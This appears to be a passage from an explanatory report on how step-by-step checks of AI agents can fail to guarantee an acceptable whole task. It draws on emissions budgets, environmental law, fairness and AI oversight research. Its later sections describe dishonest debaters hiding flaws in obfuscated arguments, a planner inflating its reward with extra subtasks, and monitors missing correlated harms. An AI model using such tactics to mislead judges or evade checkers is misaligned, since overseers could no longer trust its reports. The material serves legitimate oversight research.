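The check on manufacturing rejects a purchase that the council would accept. Uneven limits, such as 205 tonnes for manufacturing and 45 for the rest, would fix this case, but whoever sets the limits must first know roughly where the emissions fall. Any fixed division also prevents one stage from using allowance that another has left over.

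The opposite mistake, approving steps that have small effects individually but a large effect in total, is easier to make. Suppose the system buys 1,000 laptops in 100 orders of ten, each laptop causes 300 kilograms of emissions, and a person must review any order above 5 tonnes. Each order causes 3 tonnes, so all 100 pass without review, even though they total 300 tonnes. This can happen even if the system didn't split the purchase to avoid the rule, since each school might have placed its own order.

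A limit of *t* on each of *n* steps guarantees a total below the budget *B* only if

$$n \times t \le B$$

A limit of 50 tonnes for each of five stages keeps the total within the 250-tonne cap, so it is safe but too strict. A limit of 5 tonnes per order is not safe, because a hundred orders could total 500 tonnes. A limit of 2.5 tonnes would keep the total within the cap for up to 100 orders. When the system learns how to split the task, nobody knows the number of steps in advance, so no fixed limit per step is safe.

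The remedy is a running total against a shared budget, as in the earlier example of five orders. The checker accepts step *k* only if

$$e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k \le B$$

where *e* is the emissions of each step. With 3-tonne orders, the total reaches 249 tonnes after 83 orders, and the checker rejects the next one. The cap holds. But the council now has 830 laptops, and 170 pupils have none. A better check adds a forecast of what the rest of the job needs. At the first order it would compare 3 tonnes plus 99 further orders of 3 tonnes with the cap, and reject the plan while a cleaner model was still an option.

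Steps that run in parallel need one more precaution. Suppose the total stands at 246 tonnes and two branches each propose a 3-tonne order at the same moment. Either order alone would fit under the cap, but together they bring the total to 252, which exceeds it. The ledger therefore has to reserve the tonnes as soon as it approves an order, before it answers the next request. It also has to cover everyone who draws on the budget, a requirement that caused problems in environmental law.

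### Small decisions in economics, ecology and law

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how individually reasonable choices can add up to a result nobody decided on. His example is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers often preferred cars, buses or planes in good weather, and the railway lost so much revenue that it closed, although it was the one reliable service in bad weather. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose it. The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the environment in 1982. He wrote that almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, without anyone planning the overall loss. Neither paper measures how often such outcomes occur.

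By then US law already required federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they acted, and European law followed in 1985. Such laws need a way to exempt trivial projects, and a size threshold is the obvious one. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in *Commission v Ireland*, case C-392/96, deals with the consequences of using such a threshold.

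The 1985 directive required an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects for reasons such as their nature, size or location. Ireland had set thresholds by area alone, including 70 hectares for new forest, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for reclaiming land. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of rare plants and ancient remains, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of about 4 hectares each, and none had needed an assessment. Ireland replied that the Burren covers some 30,000 hectares, so the loss was under 1 per cent. The court looked at the sites together and found them likely to have significant effects. It held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds without making sure that developers could not get round the law by splitting projects.

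Ireland's rule for forests already included a running total of adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But the total covered only one applicant, so several developers could plant next to each other, each below 70 hectares, and together destroy a bog. The council should therefore keep a single ledger for the cap and count every order in it, whichever school, department or software agent places the order.

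Ireland also objected that nobody had shown abuse of the thresholds. The court answered that the wording of the rules was enough, since the directive exists to prevent damage at its source. The same reasoning applies to a purchasing system, because the council can see that 100 × 5 is more than 250 before anyone places an order.

Ireland's better argument was that assessing every small plot where a farmer cuts turf would cost more than the turf is worth. The court answered that a state can set several thresholds, with lower ones for sensitive places, because even a small project can do serious damage in the wrong location. Keeping a running total also addresses the cost problem, since adding a plot to a register costs far less than assessing it.

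US lawyers call the splitting of projects "segmentation". The main federal statute is the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970. For decades, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued the detailed rules under it. The council's 1978 rules defined cumulative impacts to include the effects of actions that are minor individually but significant together. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the council restored that definition after a 2020 rewrite, then revoked all its rules under the act in February 2025 and made the repeal final on 8 January 2026.

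Individual agencies followed. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior removed more than 80 per cent of its own NEPA rules in February 2026, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. Its procedures are now in a handbook. The Department of Agriculture completed its changes in April 2026, although the campaign group Earthjustice objected to how the department treated segmentation and connected actions.

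The Supreme Court also narrowed the law. In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, it held that the agency did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere. *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026) treats the ruling and the repeal together as changing what people can win in court. The statute remains, but protection against splitting now depends much more on each agency's procedures and on individual judges. In effect, US agencies may set narrower boundaries for their assessments, which is the legal counterpart of truncation.

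### What splitting and checking cost in energy

The best starting point for the computing footprint is a disclosure from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, caused 0.03 grams of emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept in reserve and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training, users' devices or the internet outside the data centre.

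The emissions figure is also lower because it accounts for the clean energy Google buys. The grids supplying its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but counting those purchases reduces this to 94. Using the grid average, a prompt would emit about 0.09 grams.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the energy used by the general procedure described at the beginning. Suppose a task splits into three subtasks and each of those splits into three again. Each of the four tasks that split needs five calls: three to propose subtasks, one to decide that the answers are enough, and one to write the result. Each of the nine that do not split needs two. That makes 38 calls, or 9 watt-hours at Google's figure, compared with 0.24 watt-hours for a single direct answer. Checking all 12 proposed subtasks and all 13 answers brings the total to 63 calls and 15 watt-hours.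 In this example, the splitting uses more energy than the checks. Designs with very many steps can use much more. MAKER, a 2025 system, solved a puzzle of over a million moves with several calls for each move. At this rate, it would have used 240 kilowatt-hours per million calls.

The estimate is probably too low for agents, partly because it is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy. Calculating total energy use requires the mean, which is usually higher in a distribution like this.

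Agents use much more energy in measurements. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an open model with 27 billion parameters on 50 software-repair tasks and measured the power draw of the whole server. One task took 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, as much as about 3,500 median Gemini prompts. However, the server handled one task at a time, and it used 63 times as much energy per word fragment written as when it answered many chat requests at once. If running many tasks at once removed that whole difference, a task would take about 13 watt-hours. Some of the difference would remain because it comes from waiting for tools and rereading a growing history, so an agent on a busy service probably uses between 13 and 830 watt-hours per task.

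Energy per turn rose during each run as the history grew. Giving each subtask a fresh, short context might therefore offset some of the extra energy used by splitting. Luo and colleagues suggest managing context to save energy but did not test it. A checker that has to read the complete record uses more energy because its context is longer.

In *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) provide the closest evidence on how much checking adds to emissions. They had GPT-4.1-mini solve 100 mathematics problems, then criticise its own answers and revise them. One call per problem gave 44 per cent correct answers and an estimated 84 milligrams of emissions. Three calls gave 59 per cent correct answers and 236 milligrams, 2.8 times the emissions of one call. Two more rounds of revision raised emissions to 391 milligrams with no measurable gain in accuracy. The larger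 GPT-4.1 got 60 per cent right in a single call but caused 354 milligrams of emissions, so the smaller model with two extra calls achieved nearly the same accuracy with lower emissions.

Those figures count only the text the model writes. Omitting the text it reads is another case of truncation error, this time in the footprint of the computing. Reading takes much less energy per word than writing, but a checker typically reads a long record and writes a short verdict, so this method probably understates checks more than it understates ordinary work. For software repair with three commercial models, Ruf and colleagues estimate 2.3 to 42 watt-hours per task, and the text read made up over 99 per cent of the total.

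Choosing a different model can affect energy use more than adding a check. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that one open model used 6.4 times as much energy as another of similar size, averaged over the same tasks and set-ups. Some checks save energy, for example by ending a run that would have failed anyway, which is the idea behind *AgentStop* (2026).

The AI steps and checks add little to the emissions from the laptops. Suppose the purchase takes 1,000 steps, each using as much energy as a software-repair task on Luo and colleagues' server, and that checking doubles the energy. The total is 1,660 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.57 tonnes of emissions at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the 240 tonnes from the laptops. If the checks lead the council to a model that causes 1 kilogram less per laptop, they save a tonne, which is more than the whole process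 emits. The same procedure would not be justified for a purchase as small as a box of pens.

A system can also track its energy use while it works. *ProgRouter* (2026) assigns the parts of a job to models of different sizes, estimates the energy of each call and aims to keep the long-run average within a budget, which was 4,800 joules (1.3 watt-hours) in one setting. The estimates include the coordinating model's own calls, so the energy used to split the job is counted. They cover only computing, however, and a purchasing system would still need life-cycle data for the goods it orders. Because the budget applies to an average, one job can exceed it if others use less. *ProgRouter* also treats the energy used outside the graphics processor as negligible, whereas Luo and colleagues found that other parts of the machine used 41 to 45 per cent of the energy on a server with processors from the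 same family.

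## When approved steps guarantee an acceptable whole, in theory

Emissions add up, so the council can enforce its cap with a running total. Other criteria combine in other ways, and approval of every step tells us about the whole only if we know how. That is the job of a composition rule. For a metric *m* and steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is a function *g* with

$$m(\text{whole}) = g(m(s_1), m(s_2), \dots, m(s_n))$$

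For emissions, *g* is the sum. Anyone who knows *g* can work backwards to a limit for each step that keeps the whole acceptable. Sometimes no *g* exists, because two jobs can have the same scores at every step and still differ as wholes. In those cases, step scores alone are not enough to determine whether the whole is acceptable.

### Bans and privacy losses

The simplest case is a ban on a type of act, which the whole task breaks exactly when at least one step does. If no message sent during a purchase contains a request to a bidder for a gift, nobody asked for gifts during the purchase. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) defines agent safety in this way, counting a run as unsafe if the agent ever asks its computer to run a program from a dangerous class. A perfect check on each request would therefore be a perfect check on the run.

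They then prove that no such check can exist if the class of dangerous programs depends on what programs do. Their class contains every program that behaves like a known dangerous one, however it is written. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to such a class. They also prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will request a dangerous program. In their proof, an agent runs a harmless program *p* and, if *p* finishes, a dangerous program *q*. The agent is therefore dangerous only if *p* finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Limiting memory and running time makes the question computable, but answering it is still impractical in the worst case.

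This matters mainly when the step is code that the agent has just written, rather than an action with a fixed form, such as sending a message or placing an order. Even then, the council could keep the ban intact by allowing only programs that someone has already verified, though it would refuse many harmless new ones. The proof rules out only a checker that never allows a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one.

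Privacy also has a known rule. Suppose the council publishes statistics about pupils' needs and adds random noise to protect them. Under differential privacy, a release has a privacy loss of ε if adding or removing one pupil's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. In basic composition the losses add:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

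A table with a privacy loss of 0.1 changes any probability by about 11 per cent at most. Ten such tables have a total loss of up to 1, which can change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. The true loss may be smaller, and tighter rules exist for long series of releases, but the sum is always a safe upper bound, even if somebody chooses each new question after seeing the earlier answers. So a privacy budget needs the same shared ledger as the emissions cap.

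### Capabilities that combine

A ban on an outcome is harder to enforce than a ban on an act. Suppose no bidder may learn a rival's price. An agent that can both read the bids and message bidders can leak a price. If one subtask can read all the bids but cannot send messages, and another can message bidders but cannot read the bids, neither can leak a price.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. He describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that the rules make reachable from it. If *u*₁ is reading bids, *u*₂ is messaging bidders and *f* is leaking a price, then

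$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Two parts that are each acceptable alone can together reach a forbidden capability *f*, even in a system with only three capabilities and one rule with two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, this could not happen, because one of the parts would already have reached *f* on its own. Approving each part separately is therefore sound in any system where no forbidden capability needs two other capabilities in combination.

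Such systems may be uncommon. Spera examined 900 runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found rules with several conditions in 42.6 per cent of them. That figure measures how often tools depend on each other jointly, which is much more common than harm from such dependence. He also concedes that the underlying mathematics is old, and that security researchers have studied attacks through combined permissions for decades. (He has a provisional patent on the verification method, so he has an interest in the need for it.)

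In practice, this means checking the joined set. Computing its closure takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list, so the check is quick once somebody has written the list. Writing the list is hard, because if nobody thinks of the rule that connects reading bids, messaging bidders and leaking prices, the closure will not contain the leak, just as a life-cycle inventory omits a process that no analyst listed.

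### Fairness across stages

When people or bids pass through several stages of selection, the overall ratio between two groups' success rates is the product of the ratios at each stage. US federal hiring guidelines, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the council hires staff in three stages, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and an auditor applies this four-fifths rule to each stage.

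| Stage | Group A: pass rate and number left | Group B: pass rate and number left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 80%, 800 left | 68%, 680 left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Written test | 50%, 400 left | 42.5%, 289 left | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 25%, 100 left | 21.25%, 61 left | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Each stage passes, but the process as a whole falls far below 0.8. To guarantee 0.8 overall, each of three stages would need a ratio of at least 0.93 (the cube root of 0.8), and each of ten stages would need 0.98. A ratio of 0.98 might mean pass rates of 50 and 49 per cent, a difference too small to detect reliably with 1,000 applicants in each group. The auditor would do better to multiply the stages' ratios or count who gets hired.

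Here at least a composition rule exists. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that other kinds of fairness have none. They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, under which two people who are similar for the purpose of a task must have similar chances. If *p* is a person's chance of a good outcome and *D* measures how much two people *u* and *v* differ in what matters for the task, then

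$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u, v)$$

Their running example is a website with one advertising space, which an employer and a grocery service both want. Suppose two visitors, Ana and Ben, are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each with a probability of 0.8, which is fair. The grocery service bids for Ana with a probability of 0.9 and for Ben with 0.3, which is also fair if Ana is much more likely to buy groceries. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and Ben with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An auditor who checked each bidder separately would find nothing wrong with either.

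Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair together under every tie-breaking rule. The combination stays fair if the system first draws lots between the tasks and then runs only the winning task's classifier. With even odds, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.4. The drawback is that the space stays empty more often.

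Whether a combination is fair can also depend on the definition of fairness. Dwork and Ilvento consider two groups of students who apply to colleges. Everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance at each college. In group A, half the students have a chance of 1 and half have 0.5, so the groups have the same average chance at any single college. After two applications, however, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 in group B but averages (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875 in group A. The combination therefore fails a test of group fairness. A comparison of individuals would show an improvement, because the gap between the strongest and weakest students' chances has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25.

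Individual fairness can fail in the same setting. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in ability, and one has a 0.1 chance of acceptance at each of two colleges while the other has a 0.2 chance at each. Their chances of at least one acceptance are 0.19 and 0.36, a gap of 0.17, which is larger than their difference in ability. With chances of 0.5 and 0.6 at each college, the gap is only 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento show that if a set of classifiers is fair in this sense and gives everyone at least an even chance, adding another classifier that meets the same two conditions keeps the whole set fair.

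They also show that parts which look unfair can make up a fair system. Whether such a system is acceptable is a moral and legal question, which the U.S. Supreme Court faced in *Connecticut v. Teal*. A Connecticut agency required candidates for permanent supervisory posts to pass a written test first. Counsel told the Court at the hearing that 26 of 48 black candidates passed, compared with 206 of 259 white candidates. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.68, well below four-fifths. The agency then promoted 11 of the 26 and 35 of the 206, so black candidates who passed were promoted at about 2.5 times the rate of white candidates who passed. Overall, the agency promoted 22.9 per cent of the black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white ones, a ratio of 1.7, which is the product of the ratios at the two stages.

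Connecticut argued that this total was a complete defence, but the court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the statute protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other members of a candidate's group does not make up for shutting her out with an unfair test. The ruling did not make the test illegal, because Connecticut could still try to show that it measured skills the job required. Justice Powell argued in dissent that since the candidates had relied on group figures to prove their case, the state should be free to answer with group figures for the whole process. The federal agencies took a middle position in their guidelines. They would not usually act against one stage if the total showed no adverse impact, but a rejected candidate could still sue.

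Powell's point about consistency is persuasive if the aim is to protect groups, but if the aim is to protect individuals, Brennan is right that a good total cannot make up for a bad stage. A council that cares about both aims has to check each stage as well as the total, because either can be fair when the other is not.

### Part-to-complete generalisation

Composition rules need a metric that somebody can write down, and nobody has one for human values in general. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, rely instead on part-to-complete generalisation, the hope that acceptable parts will add up to an acceptable whole. They need it because they want to train a planner, an AI model that takes on tasks too hard for any person to judge as a whole.

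1. People train a second model, of roughly human ability, to follow their values on tasks that they can judge themselves. They repeat this regularly, because values change.
2. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
3. The human-level model solves each subtask and then scores each solution for how well it fits human values.
4. The planner combines the solutions.
5. A rule-based verifier tests whether the combined result is correct.
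6. Reinforcement learning updates the planner, with the reward

$$\text{reward} = R + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

where *R* is the verifier's score for the whole and each *r* is the human-level model's score for one subtask.

No term in this reward measures whether the whole is acceptable, since *R* covers only correctness. The sum is also a poor way to combine scores, because a planner could earn more by creating more subtasks, a problem Gandhi and colleagues avoided by averaging, and because nineteen harmless subtasks would easily outweigh one harmful one. Both faults would be easy to fix, but the missing term would be harder to add, because the algorithm is meant for tasks that nobody can judge as a whole.

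Mai and colleagues illustrate the danger with a dinner booking. An agent has to find a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, and it has three sound subtasks: ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that is on everyone's list, and book a table. The agent should ask everyone, find the overlap and book once. But it could also combine these subtasks badly, by booking a table at every restaurant each person names and looking for the overlap afterwards. With five people who like four restaurants each, that makes up to 20 bookings for one dinner. Each booking is ordinary on its own, and a verifier that tests only whether the group has a table everyone likes would pass the result too.

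One of their three proposed remedies is to restrict how the planner may combine solutions, for example by allowing only sequences or trees. In the dinner program, the bad combination has a loop inside a loop (for each person, for each restaurant), so a ban on nested loops would have blocked it. But a program could have the same fault without nested loops if it first collected all the names into one list and then made a booking for each name.

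Another remedy is to avoid making subtasks too simple. The smaller the subtasks, the more of the decision is made when the planner combines them, and nobody checks that step. If the subtask were "get this group one table that suits everyone", its judge would see all 20 bookings. However, larger subtasks are harder to judge, and tasks are usually split to make judging easier. Mai and colleagues suggest making subtasks about as difficult as the human-level model can still understand and verify.

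They also suggest that the planner's complete solution should come with a high-level summary for the human-level model to judge. This is an imperfect check of the whole task, but it is the most promising of the three because it evaluates the combined steps directly. Its weakness is that a summary can be true and still omit what makes a plan bad, as "Booked a table at a restaurant everyone likes" does for the bad plan. Requiring the summary to list every action with an outside effect would make it longer, but would also make it much harder for a bad plan to get past a judge.

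Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent, by analogy with findings that strong models trained on weaker models' judgements often pick up the intent behind them. They also argue that a planner would find it hard to cheat in how it combines the parts, since it would have to satisfy many separate constraints at once. Their own restaurant example counts against this argument, because the bad plan easily satisfies every constraint on the parts. They say the question is empirical and suggest testing it by having non-experts give feedback on the parts of a specialist task, then comparing the result with what experts think of the whole. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. The group's project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, also describes it as a position paper and lists only one other output, a talk.

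### Harm from actions that comply with policy

In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) describes harm that builds up over much longer than the single evening of the dinner plan. His example is a content platform whose system generates posts, promotes the ones that attract attention, and learns from the response. Each of these actions is defensible on its own. But promoted posts change what people click on, which changes the data the system learns from, which changes the next posts. Eventually a few kinds of content may crowd out the rest, and moderators may have far more to review than they can handle, although no action broke a policy.

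He concludes that responsibility is a property of the states a system can reach. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the system and its surroundings at time *t*, and *R* is the set of acceptable states, the requirement is

$$x(t) \in R \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

To enforce it he uses Petri nets, diagrams of counters and events. Each event takes tokens from some counters and adds tokens to others, so the net tracks repetition. The council could use one for its reviews. Suppose the policy lets the purchasing system place an unusual order at once if it also sends the order to an official for review. The system places 20 such orders a day and the official reviews 15. Every order complies with the policy, but after 20 working days 100 orders are waiting and the review has become a formality.

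Now suppose the council issues 30 permits. Each unusual order uses up a permit, and each completed review returns one. Unused permits and unreviewed orders then always add up to 30, so the backlog can never exceed 30, whatever the system does and in whatever sequence. This rule checks only single steps, but it does limit the total backlog because the count of unused permits carries over from one step to the next.

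Basir's argument is conceptual, and he only outlines the proofs. His main theorem comes close to restating his definition of a responsible system as one that cannot reach an unacceptable state. He also claims that if such a state is reachable, neither a training objective nor later oversight can guarantee that the system will avoid it. That holds for a system that keeps exploring, but not obviously for one whose behavior has become fixed. The harder task is to define which states are unacceptable and find counters that track them. "Loss of diversity" on a content platform, for example, is harder to count than an order backlog, and if a net counts the wrong thing, its guarantee may not rule out the unacceptable state.

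### Checkers that make mistakes

All of this assumes a checker that is always right. Real checkers raise false alarms and miss harmful steps, and both kinds of error increase with the number of steps.

A checker that wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe steps will raise 10 false alarms on average in a job with 1,000 safe steps. The chance that it raises none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If every alarm stops the work, almost no long job will finish without interruption. If 3 of the 1,000 steps are harmful and the checker catches 90 per cent of harmful steps, it will raise about 2.7 true alarms along with the 10 false ones. About four in five alarms are then false, and a reviewer who learns to expect this may start approving flagged steps without checking them.

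The effect of missing a harmful step depends on whether each step does damage by itself or only in combination with others. Suppose three steps are harmful, and the checker catches each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If each step does damage by itself, such as three orders from a factory that uses forced labour, the checker has to catch all of them. The probability of that is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and for ten harmful steps it falls to 35 per cent. But if the damage needs all three steps together, as when one step reads a price, another copies it into a draft and a third sends the draft, stopping any one of them is enough. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. The checker therefore protects much better against a harm that needs several detectable steps than against several separate harms. This advantage applies to the price leak only if each step looks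 suspicious by itself, which is not the case in Spera's examples.

The figure of 99.9 per cent also depends heavily on the checker's errors being independent. Checkers often miss related steps for the same reason, such as a missing document, a gap in the rubric, or an agent that describes all its actions in the same flattering way. Suppose the checker always misses 8 per cent of the kinds of harm it meets and catches the rest 97.8 per cent of the time, which still averages 90 per cent. If all three harmful steps are of one kind, the results change as follows.

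| How the errors are related | All three caught | At least one caught | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Blind to 8 per cent of kinds of harm | 86% | 92% | 8% |
| Always right or wrong together | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The average number of missed steps is 0.3 in every row. Correlation makes it more likely that no steps are missed, but also up to 100 times more likely that every step is missed. Someone who measures only the average catch rate on single steps cannot tell the rows apart.

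Correlated mistakes also limit how much a second checker helps. If two independent checkers each catch 90 per cent of harmful steps, and the system stops when either objects, together they catch 99 per cent. The chance of catching all three harmful steps rises from 73 to 97 per cent, while false alarms roughly double to 20 per 1,000 safe steps. If the second checker is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, it may repeat most of the first one's mistakes and add very little. The same applies to several copies of a model voting on each step. A different kind of checker, such as a fixed rule used alongside a language model, is more likely to make different mistakes.

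### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a checker that judges every step correctly may not help if there are too many steps to check. One proposal for supervising very capable AI is debate, in which two AI models defend opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters break their claims into smaller ones until one is simple enough for the judge to decide. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe testing such debates with people in all the roles and finding what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error, while neither debater knows where the error is.

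Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. An honest debater says it has factors and points to a mathematical test that detects this without finding them. A dishonest debater says it has none and splits that claim into two smaller ones, that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims, and almost every small claim the judge examines will be true.

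Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and draw the right conclusion. They worried more about their physics questions, for which they could build dishonest arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. To build one, the debater asserts a sub-claim that sounds relevant, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten such claims will all be true only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the debater almost certainly has at least one false premise to argue from. The debater does not know which premise is false, so no step contains a deliberate lie to expose.

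Something similar could happen with the council's ban on forced labour. Suppose the laptop batteries contain cobalt, and every shipment has a certificate from a licensed mine. The licensed mines can produce 10,000 tonnes a year, but the certificates add up to 11,000. Some of them must be false, though each looks valid. A checker who opens 50 of 5,000 certificates has a 1 per cent chance of including any particular false one, and may not recognise it. Here the total reveals the problem, but in a debate about a hard question the honest side may have nothing as convincing, only an expert's sense that the conclusion is wrong.

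Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough that a search would find even a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Making every step explicit may not be possible anyway. Brown-Cohen points out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) that a version of a computation that people can judge step by step may be far too long for an AI to write out, even if the AI's own computation is short.

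Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for a related trick, in which every claim is true but the claims together suggest something false. The honest debater cannot win by attacking any single claim, so they added a question to every round about which overall answer is better, given the sub-answers. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question. In effect, this checks recomposition at each level of the task tree, which Mai and colleagues' training algorithm does not do.

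### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscation problem with new rules. One model, the prover, still splits the claim, but the other model, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer to the main question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the correct answer is yes.
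2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are.
4. The prover picks one subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and the debate moves down to it. The prover has to say whether the estimate is too high or too low.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim. The prover gains if it named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, and gains more the larger the error was. There are similar, smaller rewards on the way down for spotting that the estimator's probabilities at one level do not fit those at the next.

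Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and give zero probability to all ten being true. If the prover then picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average gain of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because the estimator's probabilities can reflect uncertainty about where the flaw is.

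An honest prover wins if it can answer every subclaim correctly (the paper's term is "provable") and if small errors in the parts have only small effects on the conclusion ("stability"). If each sub-answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

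Stability is hard to satisfy under the kind of rule this report covers, where the whole is acceptable only if every step is. Suppose 1,000 steps are grouped into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on for ten levels. Each pair fails if either half fails, so ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels, so ten levels need about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates. That is no better than checking all 1,000 steps. The method saves effort when evidence overlaps and a few bad pieces do not matter, as with the drug studies, but it saves little when a single step can violate a ban.

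If the assumptions fail, the protocol tends to reject correct arguments rather than accept false ones. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average even without stability, but a correct argument that depends delicately on every part will tend to lose, so some true answers will stay out of reach. The estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover as long as each split has few parts. The bound grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, so going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 33,000.

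The theorem also concerns averages over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right answer on any particular one. It proves that a good enough estimator exists but does not give a way to find it. The construction in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator by itself. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

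Finally, the protocol treats the human verdict on the last claim as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved. If the officials who judge the cobalt certificates all accept the same worthless stamp, both models will learn to accept it too.

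## Experiments with people who each see one part of a task

Debate, like most schemes for checking steps, ends with a person judging one small claim. Experiments can test whether people judge well when they see only a piece of a task, but not how a model would behave after being trained to pass those judgements, so the error rates below may be too optimistic.

### Passing notes in a relay

Someone who splits a task and then solves every piece alone still remembers the whole task. By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests of this kind, and it planned to bring in about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when each person is isolated (Ought, 2018). By December, it had also started Relay, a web app for exploring how people divide up work when the software doesn't make them use a question-and-answer format (Ought, 2018).

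Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans published *Solving Math Problems by Relay* in July 2020, and GreaterWrong includes it in its index of Ought's work. Each participant had ten minutes to work on a problem before passing on notes. Participants spent some turns cleaning up the notes and setting out clear next steps.

Someone in a relay might spend a turn shortening the notes because long notes leave later people less time for the problem. Suppose that each turn lasts ten minutes, writing notes takes two, and every earlier turn adds half a minute of reading. The fifth person has six minutes left for the problem, and the seventeenth has none. Halving the notes can then help more than another attempt, but whoever shortens them has to guess which details a later person will need.

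A failed relay is weak evidence against the factored cognition hypothesis, because the hypothesis allows for far more helpers than a volunteer experiment can recruit. It is better evidence of how much useful context fits into a handover note.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested the judging of pieces.

1. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it that is at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false.
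2. The expert supports the claim, even a false one, with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with short quotations.
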